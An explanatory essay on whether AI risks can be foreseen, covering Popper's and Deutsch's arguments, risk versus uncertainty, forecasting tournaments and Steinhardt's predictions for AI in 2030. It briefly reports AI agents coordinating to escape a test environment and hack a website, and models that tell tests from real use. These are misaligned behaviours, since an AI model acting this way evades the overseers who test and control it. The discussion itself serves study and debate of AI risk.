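# The "unknown unknowns" argument about AI risk, and whether early warning can take the place of foresight

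## What "unknown unknowns" means in the debate over AI risk

The "unknown unknowns" argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the claim that the worst harms future AI systems could do are ones nobody has yet thought of. Some people conclude from this that preparing for particular dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered diseases, is mostly wasted effort. Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should restrain the technology before anyone knows what it will do. The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous in 2002, when US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it at a press briefing about Iraq.

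One example is a May 2026 response to "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published a year earlier by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The essay treats AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised the essay and accepted much of it. He agreed that earlier technologies also brought bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a chaotic period before regulation caught up, and that the American economy that spring, with average growth and unemployment under 5 percent, fitted the pattern. Thompson then asked what would follow if the essay were wrong. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better model, which builds a better one still. He pointed out that cars, though they changed the world,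 never turned themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated a 60 percent chance of AI crossing the threshold of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson on May 21 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares their essay's name. They read him as arguing that every general-purpose technology creates new risks that are hard to understand from past patterns, and that AI is stranger still. In their reading, AI's abilities are emergent, meaning that they appear without anyone having designed them, so even the companies that build it don't know its dangers. They take him to conclude that government may take extraordinary steps, even forbidding a company to sell a product. Thompson's own wording is more guarded. In a passage they quote in a note to the version on the Knight First Amendment Institute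 site, he writes that he can understand a plan to treat AI as normal and also a plan to treat it as abnormal. They infer his support for restrictions from his verdict that AI is in fact abnormal. They propose instead to make society better at absorbing shocks from any source.

In April, Thompson (2026) had written about Anthropic's decision to hold back a model, Claude Mythos, because of its skill at hacking, and the examples that Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to him come from cybersecurity and biology. People had described both kinds of harm for years, but the developers could not say when a model would acquire the skill or how much damage would follow. The dispute is therefore largely about the timing and severity of known dangers, although it appears to be about unknown unknowns. The terms need clearer definitions before anyone can judge it.

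### Risk and uncertainty

In everyday speech a risk is anything bad that might happen, but regulators use the word more narrowly. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, defines risk in terms of how likely an event is and how severe its effects would be. When nobody can reliably estimate one or both of these, the situation is one of uncertainty. An insurer who knows that one house in 2,000 burns down each year, at an average loss of $200,000, faces a risk, and can multiply the two figures to get an expected annual loss of $100 per house. If the same insurer had to cover a town built of some untried material, it would have no reliable figures to multiply. The three writers treat AI-assisted hacking as a case of uncertainty. We may know that AI systems help with certain cyber tasks and still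 have no good estimate of how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become.

The difference has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into tiers by risk. It bans some uses, sets requirements for high-risk ones and leaves those with minimal risk alone. This assumes that someone can tell which tier a system belongs in. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to object that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the related argument that risk management was developed for software built to precise specifications, while generative AI models tend toward endless variety and will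 interact with human systems that are already complex.

"Incalculable" may be too strong a word, though. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that came to prominence in the Apollo space program and later spread to nuclear power. In the paper's version, assessors give a probability range, perhaps an order of magnitude wide, instead of a precise figure, and state the evidence and assumptions behind it. A regulator who has reason to put the yearly chance of a harm between one in a thousand and one in a hundred still knows something useful, although how useful depends on the reasons, which for AI are often thin.

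People can be uncertain in this way and still know what the harm is. An official who cannot estimate the probability of an AI-assisted cyberattack can still describe one. An unknown unknown is a harm that the official has not thought of and so could not describe.

### The four cells

Wisakanto and colleagues sort these states of knowledge with a grid commonly called the Rumsfeld matrix. It classifies a risk by whether the people assessing it are aware of it and whether they understand it.

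| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Aware** | Known known | Known unknown |
| **Not aware** | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |

Fraud with AI tools is a known known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped produce, finds that the use of AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The scale of a harm can therefore be uncertain even when it belongs to the best-understood category.

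A known unknown is a harm that someone has described but whose likelihood or size is uncertain. The leading AI example is help with making biological weapons. Experts can describe the rough steps involved and argue about each one, but they have not settled whether a model makes a real difference to someone without training. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

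Rumsfeld left the unknown known out of his remarks. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term for a danger that people understand in theory but overlook in practice, usually because their tests miss it. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes what is arguably an example. AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, coordinated to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website. The idea that an AI system might escape its test environment was familiar, but the people running this environment presumably didn't know it had a way out.

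Wisakanto and colleagues can describe unknown unknowns only in general terms, as new failures that arise from a combination of factors nobody anticipated, with no data and no earlier hint. They cannot give a specific example, because a failure they could name would no longer be unanticipated. Their advice is also general, which is to keep revising the assessment, look for odd failures and leave a generous margin for error. Real instances can be identified only in hindsight. The usual example is the printing press, whose first users had no idea of the upheavals it would help to bring.

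The matrix does not specify who has to be aware of a harm, and this ambiguity matters for the rest of the report. A virologist can already know about a harm that is new to an AI company. Thompson's phrase, as Kapoor and Narayanan report it, concerns what developers do not know, which is a much easier condition to meet than being unknown to everyone. In the strict sense, an unknown unknown is a harm that nobody has described. By that standard, most of the dangers raised in arguments about AI policy, including runaway self-improvement, are known unknowns.

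### One premise, two conclusions

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the best-known version of the dismissive argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody at the start of the age of print or of fossil fuels foresaw what either would do, and that nobody now is good at predicting the medium or long-term results of a radical technology. He therefore thinks the right response to forecasts of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as rather unlikely. He also suspects that the forecasters are fooling themselves. Destruction is easier to describe than a coherent changed world, so people get gloomier the longer they argue about the future. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", but he supports practical work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has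 helped to fund it.

Others start from much the same premise but want to slow down, because nobody can promise that what is coming will be manageable if nobody can understand it. Kapoor and Narayanan read Thompson as holding this view. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,000 people in July 2026, warns of a real risk that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has repeatedly urged a global pause.

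A premise that is used to reach both conclusions cannot establish either one by itself. Scott Alexander made half of this point in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One could list dozens of things its crew might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, but this would not justify putting the danger at 1 in 100 or less, because the items on the list may not be equally likely. He thinks it is little better to appeal to the record of past inventions, none of which killed humanity, because someone else can point to the record of more intelligent species replacing their predecessors, and then the two must argue over which record applies.

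Alexander's rule of assigning a 50 percent probability under total uncertainty has the same problem he finds in the list of alien motives. It cannot be 50 percent likely that AI kills everyone, 50 percent likely that it makes everyone rich and 50 percent likely that it changes little, since at most one of these can happen. But he offers the rule mainly for statements about which one knows nothing, and he doesn't need it for his larger point that anyone who calls an outcome unlikely should give a reason beyond uncertainty.

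To the objection that no one would board a plane with so little idea of whether it could land, Cowen answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long calm Americans have lived in is ending anyway, AI could bring immense benefits, a pause would let China lead, and international cooperation is out of reach. This argument is stronger than the fallacy, but it relies on forecasts. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, imperfectly, and some of these claims may be short-term predictions. But his appeal to "immense benefits" is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can foresee the technology's effects. The case for caution also depends on a prediction about AI, because not knowing the effects is a reason to stop only if there is some reason to think they will be very bad or hard to reverse.

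The dismissive use is the main subject here because it has the more drastic practical consequence. A person who fully accepts it has no reason to look for particular dangers. The cautious use is discussed where it bears on whether to look for them. Kapoor and Narayanan fall into neither camp. In a guide to their thesis on AI as Normal Technology, they say that its core is a causal account of how AI and society interact, rather than any specific impact, and that people will be better able to prepare for later changes once the ones they describe have happened.

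### The evidence dilemma

Officials deciding how to respond to AI risks face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

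Part of the trouble is that AI improves quickly. In the year before Bengio and colleagues' report appeared in February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. A careful study that takes a year will therefore describe a system much weaker than those in use when it is published. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release. Régis and her coauthors stress in their OECD post that the companies know more than governments do. They also point out that AI use continues to spread during any delay, with the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rising from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

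In 2025, some companies faced a small version of this dilemma when they could not rule out that their models would help people make weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards because of that possibility, although nobody had shown that the models were dangerous in this way. If the danger proves small, legitimate biologists will have had requests refused for little benefit. If it proves large, the safeguards may have come just in time or may have been too weak.

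The evidence dilemma is about known unknowns. Evidence on whether AI helps people build weapons can accumulate because people know what to test for. Nobody is gathering evidence on a harm nobody has described, and waiting another year will not by itself produce any. Someone who thinks all the important harms are still undescribed does not face this dilemma and can only choose between going ahead and stopping.

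### Four positions, and two meanings of "replace"

People in this debate take four positions. Cowen holds that no one can foresee the dangers of future AI, so trying to anticipate them is pointless. The physicist David Deutsch supplies a philosophical basis for this view. Others reply that one can name the fields in which AI is likely to outdo humans, and give reasons, without knowing the details. A third group would watch for early signs of harm and decide in advance what to do when they appear, for example through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has promised to act. Kapoor and Narayanan hold the fourth position, that effort should go into making society able to limit damage and recover from a shock, whatever its source.

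Early warning is an appealing replacement for the unknown-unknowns argument because it seems to let people prepare for dangers while accepting that foresight is limited. "Replacement" can mean that watching for signs is better advice than "nothing can be anticipated". That claim would be fairly easy to support with examples of dangers that gave a detectable sign early enough for people to act, and on which people did act. It can also mean that watching makes prediction unnecessary, so that people can stop naming dangers and wait for instruments to detect them.

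The second meaning is much harder to satisfy, because a detector would have to go off for a harm that no one has described, and it is not obvious what such a detector would measure. A smoke detector spares a household from predicting when or where a fire will start, but its inventor had to know that fires happen and that they produce smoke. Similarly, a company that tests whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen already has a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm, by which steps and with what result. One can therefore think early warning is much better advice than agnosticism and still deny that it can replace foresight.

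## The case that AI risks cannot be foreseen

Tyler Cowen bases his agnosticism on the observation that people who lived through earlier upheavals did not see what was coming. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a logical reason why they could not have. He argued against "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws governing the course of history. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, excerpted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that he had long thought historicism a fruitless method and had now refuted it. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history, and no theory of history can support predictions as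 physics does, so historicism fails.

Popper found the second step convincing on its own, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this remark falls short of a proof. His formal proof, published in *The Open Universe* (1982), is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

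McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation by comparing population growth with a finite supply of resources. Malthus had no way of knowing what people would later learn about growing food. McDonough adds that Marx undermined his own forecast by publishing it, since capitalists could read about the faults of their system and repair them. Likewise, if a company reads a forecast of AI-assisted attacks and fixes its software in time, the forecast will look wrong afterwards. The long list of failed prophecies of doom is therefore hard to interpret, since some may have failed because people acted on them.

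Popper also said that his argument rules out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge could change the outcome. Economists, for example, may still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The extent is presumably large for AI, because its developers are trying to create new knowledge as fast as they can.

### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch applies Popper's argument to technology. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that anyone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because radioactivity was a new discovery and nobody knew that it could produce energy. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster had somehow known about nuclear power. The forecaster might have concluded that the world would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century and that there would be no global warming. That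 would also have been wrong, because the forecaster could not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear energy.

Deutsch still sees a use for prediction, which he distinguishes from prophecy because it follows from a good explanation. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to vary, meaning that if its details were changed it would no longer account for what it was supposed to explain. His example comes from Jules Verne, who wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* when nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen ocean. Verne reasoned that there must be land, because the southern seas had more icebergs than the northern ones and icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. Deutsch also admires *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book that gave reasons why the Soviet system could not last and was, by his count, only five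 years out. Even a good prediction is a guess, he says, but its rivals have so far failed under criticism.

By this standard, only some forecasts about AI are prophecy. A story in which an AI system takes over the world in a particular year, through a particular company, is easy to vary, because changing the year or the company would make it no worse. The claim that a program good at finding software flaws will help people who attack software is much harder to vary.

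Like Cowen, Deutsch thinks that prophecy is biased towards pessimism. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that this is because forecasters have only today's knowledge to imagine the future with. They can extend a present danger into the future, as Malthus did, but they cannot include remedies that nobody has invented yet.

This plausibly explains a common mistake, but it is a weak reason to discount every warning. Someone who knows about the bias can correct for it by giving some weight to remedies not yet invented, and there is then no reason to think their estimate is still too pessimistic. Today's knowledge leaves out future dangers as well as future remedies. In 1930 nobody could have listed nuclear weapons among the threats of the coming century, because scientists did not discover fission until 1938. Deutsch's own example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in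 1894 that science had found the most important fundamental laws. Michelson expected too few surprises of any kind, which is not quite the same as pessimism.

### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a narrower conclusion for different reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that existing estimates of existential risk, here mainly the risk that AI causes human extinction, are too poorly supported to justify government action. They do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic.

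One way to estimate a risk is by induction from a set of similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers the insurer picks. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

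Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a model of how the event comes about. For asteroids, they can combine both methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can calculate how frequency falls with size and extrapolate to impacts larger than any observed. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that an AI system would need about as much computation as a human brain, but the assumption is shaky and does not address loss of control.

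That leaves forecasters with personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 remained far apart.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
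| **Forecasting experts** | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Forecasters must also allow for the possibility that their whole way of thinking about the problem is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this allowance has to be a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is mistaken. Even the most careful estimate therefore includes an arbitrary number for unknown unknowns.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, which would normally help settle whom to trust, cannot do so for AI risk. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million dangers. Such events make up so few of the questions that the two average scores hardly differ. If ε is the floor of 0.01, the gap is of order ε² under the logarithmic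 scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score. Random variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough. So a determined tournament organizer could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers, which Narayanan and Kapoor call undetectable. The questions would still have to be about something other than extinction, and skill at answering them might not carry over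 to forecasting extinction.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, where the outcome is known soon enough to grade the forecaster.

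In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish speculative risks from others. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether its true value is zero and research might tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was on course to hit or was not, so the 2 percent reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further observation removed. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, the number mostly reflects events that could still go either way, and more observation will not help much. Kapoor and Narayanan classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk.

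A speculative risk is one that people can learn about, though the label sounds dismissive. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, and astronomers responded by measuring its orbit. If misalignment is speculative in the same sense, the natural response is to study it, and Kapoor and Narayanan do favor more research on AI risks. The distinction is therefore hard to combine with Popper's argument, because if research can settle a question, we don't have to wait until the future arrives to answer it.

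### The argument in four steps

None of these writers says that preparing for AI risks is pointless. Someone who wants that conclusion from their materials needs an argument like this:

1. The future harms of AI depend on knowledge that nobody has yet created.
2. Nobody can predict that knowledge.
3. To prepare for a harm, people must predict the particular harm.
4. Therefore, preparing for the future harms of AI is idle.

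The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that whatever depends on unpredictable knowledge is itself unpredictable.

Premise 1 is too broad. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how an attacker might use AI to trick employees of a large company. The attacker scans social media for employees who have posted personal details, writes each of them a persuasive email and uses the passwords they give away. Every step is familiar, and AI mainly makes it cheaper. Similarly, they note that information about biological weapons is already widely available online. Harms like these require wider use of existing knowledge rather than new discoveries.

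Some harms from AI cannot be foreseen. An AI system might, for example, find a method of attack that no human has thought of. New knowledge will also affect how severe the familiar harms become, because defenders will learn too, just as farmers after Malthus learned to grow more food. So the size of a harm is more often unforeseeable than its kind.

Premise 2 is close to a truism, which the philosopher David Gordon considers its flaw. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he objects that Popper has defined future knowledge as knowledge we do not have now. By that definition we have none of it, but we may still be able to predict some of what people will later accept as knowledge. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they do not know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the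 exam will include any questions the students cannot answer. Gordon would happily bet that unforeseen discoveries will affect history, and denies only that logic proves it. He adds that we can know some important things about the future without knowing all of them.

Gordon also mentions, but does not rely on, the reply that people can foresee a discovery in outline. For example, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. This is arguably the more useful reply for preparation, because an official can prepare for AI-designed toxins without knowing the formula.

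Popper's formal result is also narrower than the premise, because it concerns only what a predictor can know about *its own* future results. People in laboratories already know about much of what will surprise a government next year, and the government can ask them.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A well-known objection to the unstated assumption uses an example from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI who has long warned of catastrophe, imagines watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move in a given position whoever was playing. He still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict which way a friend will turn at each corner on the drive to the airport, but can be confident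 that they will get there.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, makes the point more precisely with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue. An observer who can't do this can still assign a probability to each legal move. A second, hypothetical program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to exactly those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it probably has a strength the observer missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer therefore knows something about the likely result that is not contained in the move probabilities.

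The most obvious answer from people who doubt that AI risks are foreseeable is that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules. Yudkowsky himself limits his claim to "the confines of the chess board". According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. In the real world, the weaker side can change the rules, recruit allies or switch off the machine.

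AI systems also learn more slowly from the real world than from games. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Deutsch made a similar point about science in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the podcaster Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He argued that an AI system trying to improve its hardware would have to do experiments, which take time however fast the system thinks.

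The prediction about Kasparov also depends on knowing what he wants and what he can do. Deutsch holds that a truly creative machine would have to be able to change its own goals, which would make the outcome much harder to predict. We know that Kasparov can beat ordinary masters because he has done it so often, as one reader commented under Yudkowsky's post, but no AI system has a similar record against human society as a whole.

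These answers seem right as far as they go, and they mean that the chess example doesn't show that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity. But the assumption that we can't predict a result unless we can predict the knowledge behind it still fails, because chess is a counterexample. So is the drive to the airport, which takes place in the ordinary world. The reply applies best to tasks that resemble chess, so it fits breaking into a computer, which has a definite goal and a quick test of success, better than governing a country, which has neither.

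The appeal to fixed rules also counts against dismissing danger. The novice is safe from the chess program because the program cannot affect anything beyond the board. If the real world has no such boundary, people have less reason to be confident about what a capable AI system will be unable to do.

### Preparing for a kind of harm

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. Email filters block fraudulent messages that their designers never saw. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers to the stock market. These pause trading when prices fall too fast, whatever the cause. Both measures require a description of a kind of harm, but not a prediction of the particular email or faulty algorithm.

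Deutsch accepts Popper's argument in full and still wants people to prepare. He told Walker that the world does too little against artificially caused pandemics and that it should develop ways of deflecting asteroids faster. He would not know which pathogen or asteroid to expect. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, take a similar position on AI. They agree with Popper that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge, and they warn that malicious people may invent threats nobody could have known about. They nevertheless propose that researchers catalog past AI incidents and work out how each could plausibly have been worse. They describe the catalog as useful but incomplete preparation, and they deny that it can predict the future.

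A defender of premise 3 can answer that a kind of harm may be too broad to help. "AI might do something terrible," for example, suggests no particular precaution. Deutsch observes that present methods of asteroid defense would fail against an object from an unexpected direction. He trusts fundamental knowledge, which can protect people against dangers they have not yet thought of, more than knowledge aimed at a single danger. This is his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventions to beads drawn from an urn that may contain a black one, an invention that destroys civilization. Deutsch says the comparison leaves out how each harmless discovery reduces the number of black beads left. His argument supports science in general and is close to the case for resilience, but it does not show that specific preparations are useless.

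A better defense of the premise starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A city that buys better email filters needs to know only that fraud exists. But a government that forbids companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, places a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong, and it owes them a fairly specific account of the harm and some reason to think it likely. Premise 3 is roughly true for measures like that.

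### Confident predictions of safety

The four steps would work just as well against predictions that AI will be safe, because those predictions also depend on knowledge that nobody has created, including how to fix whatever goes wrong. Scott Alexander made a version of this point against Cowen, and it applies to the other writers too.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked below the piece how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They answer part of the question in a note, where they say they leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger because the burden of proof lies with those who would limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't show how large the danger is or support a prediction that restrictions would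 backfire. The prediction requires an argument about how restrictions work, and they offer one elsewhere, based on the dangers of concentrating AI in a few companies. Both this argument and the case for worrying about misuse are causal arguments about a future that new knowledge will affect.

Deutsch is less consistent. In the conversation with Pinker he described fear of AI doom as a passing fashion. He also said that a machine with general intelligence would be a person, that forcing it to work for us would be slavery, and that the most plausible route to an AI disaster is therefore a slave revolt. Many people will doubt this, but he was predicting a kind of harm from a technology that does not yet exist, and explaining why it would happen. He also recommended preparing for it by changing the law before anyone builds such a machine.

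### What survives

Popper's argument counts against detailed long-range scenarios, especially those in which each step depends on a discovery nobody has made. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against precise probabilities of extinction and policies justified only by such numbers. The rough ranges that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend are easier to defend, provided the assessors have evidence for them.

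A stronger claim also holds up, but it does not show that preparation is useless. If new knowledge can create new kinds of harm, nobody can know that a list of AI's dangers is complete, however carefully experts have compiled it. A government that has prepared for everything on its list may still have missed the worst danger. That is a reason to keep some money and attention in reserve, and to be suspicious of anyone who says the list is finished. The dangers already on the list still merit preparation. A hospital that cannot predict which flaw an AI-equipped attacker will find next can still patch its software and keep copies of its records offline.

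## The case for naming the fields where AI will outdo humans

A hospital that prepares for AI-equipped attackers relies on someone's judgment that AI will be good at finding software flaws. That judgment requires reasons to think the task suits machines better than people. One can look for such reasons in any field, and there may be several for mathematics and hardly any for marriage counseling. People who say that anything could happen, or that nothing can be known, don't look for these reasons and treat all fields alike.

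In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) tried to describe a typical large language model of 2030. He thought that people, himself included, kept being surprised by AI because they imagined the current system with whatever improvements felt reasonable. He preferred to extend the past trend in performance, then adjust for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down. He expected the 2030 model to be superhuman (better than the best humans working with ordinary tools) at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein engineering. He was less sure of physical skills, and gave a 40 percent chance that a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself.

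Steinhardt's essay also contains a test that does not depend on his trend lines. He expected AI to have the most effect on tasks that use skills in which it is strong relative to people, that need only data it can collect quickly, and that either break into reliable subtasks or come with automatic feedback. He expected less effect on tasks that need costly physical experiments. Other writers add further reasons, for a total of about six.

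### Six reasons to expect superhuman skill

Automatic checking probably matters most. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from research showing that human experts improve with practice only if they find out how well they did. It cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters become good at their jobs, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly do not. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a different puzzle each time and may never learn the answer.

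A program that learns by trial and error needs feedback for the same reason. Checking also helps once the program is in use, because the program can make many attempts and discard the failures. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A system that is wrong 99 percent of the time will therefore usually solve the problem, provided that a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer from the 300.

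Another reason to expect AI to outdo humans in a field is that it can practice there easily. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, but it can simulate a conversation only as well as its model of people allows. Sotala thought that recorded behavior could make up for much of this limitation. Chess players study published games by guessing the grandmaster's next move and then checking it, and an AI system could do something similar with online forums and videos. He thought that a system could master software security and mathematics largely without contact with the outside world, but that physics would probably require new experiments.

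Speed is easier to measure. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, close to the 380 that Steinhardt took as the pace of human thought. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a middle range from half to twenty times. An operator who accepts *k* times less total output can run a single copy *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, a fivefold advantage becomes 125-fold, and a day's thinking takes minutes. This helps in a race, such as when an attacker wants to use a flaw before the defender repairs it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that most work does not need fast reactions or long rapid calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole.

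Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. A company that has just trained a model can use the same computers to run thousands of copies straight away. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as generating roughly 900 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thinking, that is about 3,400 years of work. Steinhardt estimated that the developer of a 2030 model could run enough copies for 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. Copies can also pool what they learn, so if a million of them each learn for a day, every copy can gain more than 2,500 years of experience.

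More copies do not help with every task. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, Narayanan doubts that AI could be superhuman at running a company, because success means having an edge over rivals, who can use the same AI. Cotra accepts that the standard would rise for everyone. She adds that people who tried to run a company without AI advice would then be unable to compete, which is a large change even if no copy has an edge over another.

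Breadth of reading matters when the relevant facts are scattered across more documents than anyone could read. A programmer may not know that a bug in one program repeats a mistake that someone described years ago in another. GPT-4 scored 86 percent on a broad set of exams, from college physics to law. Steinhardt judged that its knowledge was probably wider than any living person's, even allowing for questions it had seen in training. He expected later models to train on material that people hardly read, such as network traffic and molecular structures.

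The last reason is that people may perform far below what is possible. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman observes that a cheap phone can do more multiplications of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Evolution did not equip people for multiplication, though it isn't inherently hard. The gap in chess is smaller. Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, and won only two games to one, with three draws. A free program on a laptop can now beat any human player, but it cannot do a lifetime's worth of human chess in a second. Newman infers that the better suited people are to a task, the longer AI will take to catch up.

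He also doubts that people are close to the limit at anything. One reason, which Sotala gives, is that the brain's energy needs and the slow signaling of its neurons restrict human intelligence, and it would be an odd coincidence if these biological restrictions fell exactly where more intelligence stops being useful.

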